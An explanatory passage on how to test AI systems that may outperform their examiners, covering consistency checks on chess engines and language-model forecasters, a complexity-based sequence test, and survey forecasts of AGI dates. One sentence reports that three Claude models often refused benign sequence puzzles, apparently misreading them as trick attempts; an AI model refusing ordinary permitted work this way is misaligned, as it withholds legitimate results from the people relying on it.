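### Catching errors without knowing the answer

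Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed a way to find mistakes in individual decisions even when nobody knows the right decision. They ask the machine two or more questions whose true answers must be related in a known way. If the machine's answers are not related in that way, at least one of them is wrong.

Their example is a machine that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup. A team cannot win the tournament without getting through the group stage, so the machine should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of that. If it gives 40%, at least one of the two forecasts must be wrong, and we know this before the tournament starts.

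Fluri and colleagues tried the idea on Leela Chess Zero, a free program that was already far better at chess than people. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The researchers compared its ratings of pairs of positions that should have the same value.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Ratings more than 0.1 apart | Ratings more than 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
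| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the move the program recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large errors were rare, but a beginner could recognise them. In one position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move that let White force checkmate. After that move, it gave Black no chance. Letting the program search eight times as many positions cut failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A search designed to find inconsistencies found up to nine times more than random sampling.

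The language models of the time did worse. GPT-4 predicted that sporting records would get worse in some later years, which is impossible for a record. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to decide on bail, it was sometimes more likely to release a suspect if they had committed more crimes.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and colleagues, 2024) later turned such checks into a score by measuring how much money a gambler could make from a forecaster's contradictions. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning the same post. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the first candidate wins, and 60 cents for a similar ticket on the second. Whoever sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. Language models that did well on this measure also tended to make more accurate forecasts. Humanity's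 First Exam also tests consistency, using families of near-identical questions, but its examiners know the answers.

A consistency check can expose a machine's errors but cannot confirm that its answers are right. A chess program that rated every position 0 would never contradict itself, but its ratings would be useless. A machine can also fail these checks and still be better than people. Leela contradicted itself hundreds of times and could still beat any human player. The checks are most useful for finding where not to trust a machine that other evidence has shown to be good.

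### Questions too hard for the examiner

Examiners have to set hard questions as well as check answers. An examiner less able than the machine can do this by starting from the answer. TheoPhysEval includes a problem of this kind that no system solved. The physicist who set it chose an equation, drew its curve and asked for the equation. Such a problem takes minutes to set, but there is no standard way to solve it.

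Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, builds a whole test on this idea. It updates the C-test, which he and Neus Minaya-Collado devised in 1998 and which used sequences of letters. The task is to continue a sequence. One of his illustrations begins:

Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro

The rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", so Albania comes next. An examiner who starts with the rule can easily write out the sequence, while the candidate has to work out the rule from the sequence.

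The C-test also assigns each item a difficulty before anyone has tried it, using Levin complexity, which is the length of a program plus the logarithm of its running time. Levin complexity, unlike the Kolmogorov complexity in Legg and Hutter's formula, is computable, at least in principle.

The logarithm comes from the length of a blind search for the right program. There are 2^ℓ programs of ℓ bits. If the right one takes τ steps to run, a search that tries them all needs at most about 2^ℓ × τ steps. The base-2 logarithm of that is ℓ + log₂ τ, so each extra bit of difficulty doubles the length of the search.

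In the new version, the computer that runs the programs is a small language model, usually Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, and the programs are descriptions in plain English. The difficulty of an item is the lowest value of

−log₂ P(p | x) + log₂ τ

among the descriptions p that get the small model to continue the sequence correctly.

- **x** is the part of the sequence that the candidate sees.
- **P(p | x)** is the probability that the small model gives to the description after seeing x. A description with a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs 10 bits.
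- **τ** (tau) is the number of tokens that the small model writes while working out the continuation.

Common knowledge adds little to the score on this scale. For example, "the kings and queens of England" scores low because the phrase is common and a language model can reproduce the list. If the small model can continue the sequence without any description, the first part of the score is zero and only the running time counts.

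One item from the test alternates between three lists: the Michelin guide's star ratings, the basic tastes and the days of the week. It begins "1 star, sweet, Monday", and the candidate sees 13 terms, which include sweet, sour, salty and bitter but stop just before the fifth taste. The next five terms are umami, Friday, 3 stars, sweet and Saturday. Without help, Qwen3-14B returned to "sweet" after bitter, because only those four tastes had appeared. The hint "basic tastes" did not fix this, but "5 basic tastes" did. That hint counts for 31.6 bits, and the 1,184 tokens the model needed add 10.2 bits, for a difficulty of 41.8 bits. Many of the models that later took the test made the same mistake as Qwen3-14B.

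### From 151 items to 51

Any sequence can continue in more than one way. After a, b, b, c, c, the next letter is c if the rule is to write the first letter once, the second twice and the third three times. It is d if the rule is to write "a" once and every later letter twice. Neither rule is much simpler than the other, so the question is unfair. Hernández-Orallo rejects such questions, or shows more of the sequence until only one simple rule fits.

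A language model, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote the items, which then had to pass three filters.

| Stage | What an item needs | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Written | A rule and the sequence it produces | 151 |
| Valid | Fresh runs of the rule give the same sequence | 107 |
| Unquestionable | No rival rule of similar cost fits the terms shown and then continues differently | 71 |
| Certified | Qwen3-14B continues the sequence correctly when given some description | 51 |

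The last filter guarantees that a fairly weak machine can solve every item once it has a description of the rule, though finding the rule may be far beyond that machine.

Twelve language models took the test, from one with 1.5 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had three attempts at every item and had to get all of the next five terms right. The correlation between an item's difficulty and the models' success was −0.79, so the models were much less likely to answer harder items correctly.

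| Difficulty in bits | Items | Success of all twelve models | Success of the six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The hardest item has a difficulty of 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls the range from 190 to 380 bits a "supra-intelligence window" for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve models. A curve fitted to its results predicts that it will succeed less than a third of the time in this range, which leaves room to measure more capable machines. A model with 14 billion parameters helped to set and certify questions that one of the year's leading models mostly failed.

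Unlike other measures of AI, the test could also provide a scale with a true zero and steps of equal size. Each model's ability is the difficulty, in bits, at which it succeeds half the time. When Hernández-Orallo repeated the measurements with two other small models in place of Qwen3-14B, the abilities stayed nearly proportional, like the same lengths in inches and centimetres, and the ranking of the twelve models hardly changed. Leike and Hutter proved that an unlucky choice of reference machine can reverse such rankings, but the three ordinary language models evidently did not differ enough to do so.

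### The limits of the C-test

The evidence is weakest for the hardest items, which matter most. Only ten items are above 190 bits, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most of its attempts. With so few items, its true success rate on questions like these could be anywhere from 3% to 56%. The difficulty estimates for these ten items also depend on a single model, because Qwen3-14B was the only one of the three small models that could certify any of them.

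The difficulty figures can be too high because they are based on the shortest description found, and further searching may find a shorter one. Two of the ten hardest items scored high largely because their descriptions had to spell out lists for Qwen3-14B, such as the colours of the rainbow and the pieces in chess. The six strongest models solved these two items on 61% and 78% of attempts.

The formula's difficulty estimates can also be too low. A secret code may have a short description and run quickly, yet produce a sequence that looks random to anyone who doesn't know the rule. The formula would rate this item as easy, though perhaps nobody could ever solve it. By luck, few such items get into the test, because a small language model cannot carry out a serious cipher in its working, but this does not fix the formula.

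The number of characters in the simplest description of the whole sequence predicts success nearly as well as the full formula does, with a correlation of −0.70 compared with −0.79. Running time is important in the theory, but including it improves the correlation by only 0.01. Hernández-Orallo keeps it because he expects it to matter more for tasks that need long calculations.

Some failures were unrelated to difficulty. Three Claude models often refused to answer, perhaps because their safety filters misclassified the sequences as attempts to trick the models. The reported results use versions that pass refused questions to another model, and any remaining refusals are counted as wrong.

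No people took the test, so it cannot yet compare machines with them. People could easily be given it, and the results could then support a limited version of the claim about 2100, that a machine can find hidden rules which the best human puzzlers cannot. They would not show whether the machine can run a hospital. All the items are in English and draw mostly on Western culture. Hernández-Orallo presents the test as the first of a series and suggests games as a next step.

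### Fields without a cheap check

Even in physics, much of the work has no answer that anyone can check. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists build theories, then ask the right questions of them, then turn those questions into calculations, and only the calculation has an answer to compare with a key. In their experience, current AI agents lack physicists' "taste" in problems and, when asked for new ones, dwell on details that a person might find uninteresting. Chandra and colleagues admit that they cannot quantify this and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

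If a machine proposed a research problem that every physicist found dull, the machine might have poor judgement, or it might have seen something they had missed. To find out, a panel could mix 100 problems from a machine with 100 from leading physicists, hide who wrote which, and see after 15 years which set had led to more discoveries. Physicists would have to work on all 200, including those that bored them, or the experiment would only measure which problems they already liked.

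Strategy at least has outcomes, which examiners can sometimes compare. To test a machine's advice to shopkeepers, they could take 200 similar shops, choose half at random to follow the machine's advice and half to follow a good consultant's, and compare the profits after two years. They can't test advice on a country's foreign policy this way, because nobody can rerun a decade with the other advice. If the policy goes well, people will disagree for generations about how much was luck.

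More philosophical work can be checked than the field's reputation suggests. Before 1963, many philosophers assumed that a justified true belief was knowledge. Edmund Gettier's three-page paper of that year, *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, described cases in which someone has good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck, and so does not seem to know it. Those philosophers had not thought of such cases, but most recognised the problem as soon as they read them. If a machine produced counterexamples like Gettier's every week, philosophers would have good reason to say that it was better than they were at finding them.

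People may accept a machine's long argument for a disputed conclusion only because the machine is persuasive. One precaution is to toss a coin to decide which side the machine argues. If it convinces the judges just as often on either side, their agreement is evidence of its skill in debate, not of which side is right.

Ethics may be the hardest subject to examine. Examiners can check whether a machine's moral judgments are consistent, and it would fail if it condemned an act by a stranger but excused the same act by its owner. But moral views can be perfectly consistent and still monstrous. Agreement with people isn't a reliable test either, because a machine wiser than people would sometimes disagree with them. In a society that accepted slavery, most judges would have given a low score to a machine that condemned it.

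Later generations might recognise that such a machine had been right, as people now do with the early opponents of slavery. But that would not help anyone deciding today whether to follow its advice, and if people form their moral views with AI's help, later generations may agree with the machine because it shaped their views. Other machines could act as judges, but people would first need a reason to trust them on ethics. Testing them on questions with known answers gives only a weak reason, because a machine that is reliable about physics may not be reliable about right and wrong.

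Relying on the best human judges will not work either if the machine is a superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it. Such a machine would outdo large groups of experts at virtually everything, presumably including judging arguments. People might still check its proofs, count its wins and catch its contradictions. For questions with no such check, a forecaster who wants the claim about 2100 to have an answer can either leave them out of the comparison or say in advance whose verdict will count.

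## Forecasts for 2100 and how their wording moves the date

Small differences in a forecasting question can move the answer by decades. The largest survey of AI researchers included two questions that look almost the same, but the forecast date was well before 2100 for one and after 2100 for the other.

### Tasks and occupations

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. A question about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", was answered by 1,714 of them. Another 774 answered a question about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents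 to both were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

| Question | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The second date should not be later than the first. A baker's job consists of tasks such as mixing dough, ordering flour and serving customers. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the baker's job too. But the gap isn't a fluke, because it was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds of the survey.

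Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point out two other differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before the question about all occupations, people had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a specific job that seems hard to automate, such as midwifery, may well give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general.

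### Asking for a year or a probability

Half of the researchers named the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. The other half were given a number of years, such as 20, and estimated the probability that the milestone would be feasible by then. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers, which show that the two methods produced different forecasts. If people had a settled view, the forecasts would be the same under both methods.

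| Question | Median answers from people naming a year | Median answers from people giving a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 50% in 20 years | 30% in 20 years, 50% in 40 years |
| Every occupation | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70 years | 2% in 20 years, 10% in 50 years |

On the question about tasks, the typical researcher who named a year put a 50% chance half as many years away as the typical researcher who gave a probability. Grace and colleagues found the same ratio when they combined all the answers, with 17 years for those who named a year and 34 for those who gave a probability. The published date of 2047 blends both groups' answers.

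### From thousands of answers to one date

Each researcher gave only three points, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. To get a single forecast, analysts fit a curve to each person's points and combine the curves. Grace and colleagues took the average probability for each year. Adamczewski took the median instead, and merged the questions about tasks and occupations, giving them equal weight.

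| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (average) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation (average) | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Both questions merged (median) | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The year 2843 results from averaging the forecasts. One large group of researchers gave a probability near zero that every occupation would be automated by 2100, and another gave one near 100%. With answers this divided, the average rises slowly while a minority holds out. The median can jump when only a few people change their answers. Suppose that six out of ten people say 100% and four say 0%. The average is 60% and the median is 100%. If two of the six switch to 0%, the average falls to 40%, but the median falls to 0%. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice.

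He is more confident about merging the two questions, because readers otherwise pick the date they like. Of 20 articles he looked at that cited the survey, six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither. The merged date of 2073 prevents readers from choosing between dates, though no respondent was asked the question it answers.

The spread of opinion is more informative than any of these dates. In the merged version, a quarter of researchers put the chance of full automation by 2103 at 25% or less, while another quarter considered it practically certain.

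### A forecast that a vote will settle

Neither of those questions names a judge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on one that does. In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The question fills in all five parts of a testable claim:

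- **Humans:** professionals at the 90th percentile of their occupation, judged by performance in 2025.
- **Tasks:** at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.
- **Conditions:** the system is on sale, and running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.
- **Judge:** a majority of the panel.
- **Deadline:** before 2100.

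A machine that replaced accountants but could not lay bricks could count as AGI under this definition, though it would not meet the standard in the researchers' question, which covers every task. A footnote in the institute's article instead describes the definition as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version raises the standard from the 90th percentile to the best human and omits the cost limit.

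The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. If it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Including the 20% chance that the panel will not agree this century lowers the overall chance to about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, by 2050 and about 0.8 × 75%, or 60%, by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% later than 2050, but before 2065. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from two separate questions.

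Deciding by vote avoids testing a machine in every office job, which nobody is likely to do. But forecasters must then predict the panel's opinion of the machines. The panel could vote yes because a persuasive product had just come out, or no because its members had come to expect more of AGI. Its membership will also have changed completely long before 2100.

In an earlier question, from 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would choose each as the best match. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that even the slow scenario was close to AGI. Connacher Murphy, an author of the institute's report, replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. If people can disagree this much about whether a description fits the present,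 a vote on whether AGI exists may be close and bitter.

Bouchard also found that the institute had reported predicted vote shares as probabilities. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress, which is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. The institute corrected its wording. The AGI question avoids this problem by asking directly for the probability of a majority.

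Murphy defended voting partly because it lets the institute reward accurate forecasts on questions that no official body will ever settle. That is a good reason to use voting for a question about 2030, but a weak one for 2100, because hardly anyone on the panel will be alive then to receive a reward.

### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. The stakes are $20,000, for charity. The rules, on the website Long Bets, are far more demanding than the 15-minute games that GPT-5 has passed:

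1. A committee chooses three judges and three human opponents, using its best judgment.
2. Each judge interviews the computer and all three people online, for two hours each.
3. The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
4. Each judge also ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the people.
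5. The people may not have had their intelligence enhanced by machines, whether inside the body or outside it.

A computer could meet the third and fourth rules even if one judge is certain it is a machine. Suppose the three judges rank the computer 4, 3 and 1, for a median of 3, and the three people have median ranks of 4, 2 and 1. The computer passes if the first two judges also call it human. Anyone who trusts the third judge's reasons will say the computer only fooled the other two.

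The test also uses only three judges. A computer with a 30% chance of fooling each judge has about a 22% chance of fooling at least two of them (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³). If several companies entered such computers, one might well pass this part of the test by luck.

The first rule gives the committee a lot of power, because an experienced AI researcher will ask harder questions than a bored volunteer. The fifth rule, which must have looked simple in 2002, is hard to apply to someone who has spent years learning to write with a chatbot's help, even if the chatbot is off during the interview.

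Kurzweil also needs someone to run the test. If no company enters a machine, Kapor wins by default, however capable the machines of 2029 are. A win for Kurzweil would show that a machine can pass for an ordinary person for two hours, not that it is smarter than one.

### A Metaculus question on general AI

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast events and build up a record of accuracy. One of its long-running questions is when someone will first devise, test and publicly announce a general AI system. To qualify, a single, unified system has to do four things.

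| Requirement | How people could still disagree |
|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose it | The result depends on who the judges are |
| Control a robot that satisfactorily assembles a detailed model car from written instructions | Assembling a model car does not show that a robot can nurse a patient or mend a roof |
| Average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject | The questions have been public for years, so a model may have trained on them |
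| Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Short problems say little about running a large software project |

"Unified" may be the hardest term in the question to apply. A company could connect a language model to a separate program that moves a robot's hands. The question requires the system to be able to do things like report on its progress while it builds the car, and the language model could do that by reading messages from the other program. People would disagree about whether this is one system or two.

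A machine that forgets everything overnight, as GPT-5 did in the memory tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, could still meet all four requirements, while one that outperformed every living scientist but could not control a robot would fail. The requirements make the question much easier to settle than "When will AGI exist?", but they cover only four tasks, and someone who disagrees with that choice will not accept the result.

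Grace and colleagues report that the median date for general AI on Metaculus fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

### Few forecasts ask about superintelligence

Most of these questions are about when machines will match people or do slightly better. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an older survey that set an even lower standard. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 170 people about a machine that could do most professions "at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave even odds of such a machine by 2040. One expert replied that they could not tell what a typical human was.

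| Forecast | Humans to beat | Work covered |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | A typical human (a tie is enough) | Most professions |
| Grace and colleagues | Human workers, not specified further | Every task, or every occupation |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Professionals at the 90th percentile in 2025 | Most non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical jobs |

None of these is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires a machine to be far better than people in virtually every field. A machine that was 1% better and 1% cheaper than people at everything would meet the standard in the researchers' question about tasks.

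Both expert surveys also asked about progress beyond human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom asked how soon a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions once a human-level machine existed. The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within 30. According to *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts' own page on the survey by Grace and colleagues, that survey asked a similar question about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", and 282 researchers gave medians of 10% within two years and 60% within 30.

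However, in the question, "vastly better" means vastly more capable *or* vastly cheaper. A machine that does every job about as well as a good employee for a hundredth of the wages would count, although few people would call it superintelligent. The 60% is therefore probably too high an estimate for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

Adamczewski's merged forecast gives a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2073. Taken at face value, the survey answers also give a 60% chance of vastly better machines within 30 years of that. Multiplying the two gives a crude estimate of a 30% chance of vastly better machines by 2103. The figure implied by the answers should be higher, since it would include cases in which human-level machines arrive after 2073 and vastly better ones follow by 2103. But the two numbers come from different groups of researchers, and the 60% may not apply equally whether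 human-level machines arrive early or late.

Public surveys suggest that wording affects people's answers. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, surveyed 1,026 Swedes in 2024. Only 28.4% thought AI would lead to machines that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, but 33.9% thought it would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control. Some may have pictured a machine that could outsmart people but not do physical jobs such as cutting hair. Others were probably reacting to the more frightening wording of the second outcome.

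### The people who answer

Grace and colleagues defend their survey on the grounds that AI researchers know the technology and that the average of many poor guesses is often better than most of the guesses. But they warn that expertise in AI is not expertise in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes "superforecasters" as well as experts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They have stayed accurate for several years, but on geopolitical questions, and nobody has a record of forecasting 75 years ahead. In the panel's 2026 survey, the superforecasters' median date for AGI, if it comes this century, was 2047, only three years before the experts'.

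Who takes part can matter as much as the wording. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people from conferences on AGI gave a 90% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of human-level machines, while the most-cited AI authors gave 50%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, many of them early in AI careers. Half the group expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The same definition gave 2047 in the larger survey.

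Staff at AI companies also have much higher expectations. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report that 91% of staff at Anthropic expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The staff see new systems before anyone else. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to take a job at such a company, and staff have a financial stake in being right.

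Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part in the survey, despite an offer of $50. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that the low response rate had distorted the results and found no large effect. Only 7.6% of those who answered had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans, so enthusiasts for the subject did not dominate the survey. The rest had given the question limited thought, which may be why its wording changed their answers so easily.

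### Errors in both directions

Some well-known predictions gave dates that were too early. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists Musk's prediction as one of four misses among five settled forecasts, though it selects the loudest predictions, which are unlikely to be the most careful. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as predicting systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That prediction has a year left, and its two uses of "almost" leave room to dispute whether it has come true.

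Recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress by more than they have overestimated it. A new round of the researchers' survey in December 2024 drew more than 1,000 responses. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median researcher did not expect AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, 28 years ahead of that date. Todd himself had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had done somewhat better and company heads had been slightly too optimistic.

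Experts also disagreed widely before the event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of the institute's experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at about 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at about 30% or lower.

AI nearly reached the level forecast for the end of 2026 before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR announced a result of 3.1 hours.

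Mathematics and software are the fields where developers can easily check answers and train AI on them, so forecasts about nursing or plumbing may not underestimate progress by as much. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect from AI on employment and economic output so far. By 2023, predicted dates had also moved later for 15 of 18 tasks in the 2016 survey of researchers.

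Because 2100 is so distant, the researchers' date of 2047 for every task could be 50 years too early and still fall within the century. Their date of 2116 for every occupation would also fall within it if that date were 17 years too late. The forecast for 2100 depends most on how much weight to give to a permanent obstacle, and estimates of that vary even more among explicit models of AI progress than among people. Grace and colleagues cite models whose median dates range from 2052 to beyond 3000.

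### The forecasts of November 2026

Some forecasters have since moved their dates much closer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than keep the best ones in the world and give up AI. In August the most bullish of them gave this only a 50% chance before 2029. They changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. That estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

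In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collects other revised forecasts and notes that many sceptics remain. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose revision is included, now expects superintelligence by 2030. The institute's panel gave its 80% figure in the spring, before METR's estimate and most of the year's results in mathematics, so a new vote might produce a higher percentage or an earlier date.

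A superhuman AI researcher would outdo people in one occupation, the one that matters most to Good's argument about an intelligence explosion. But a company could replace its last human researcher with AI in 2027 and still need people to run its canteen. Machines would not meet the standard in the researchers' survey until they could do every task, including that work, better and more cheaply than people.
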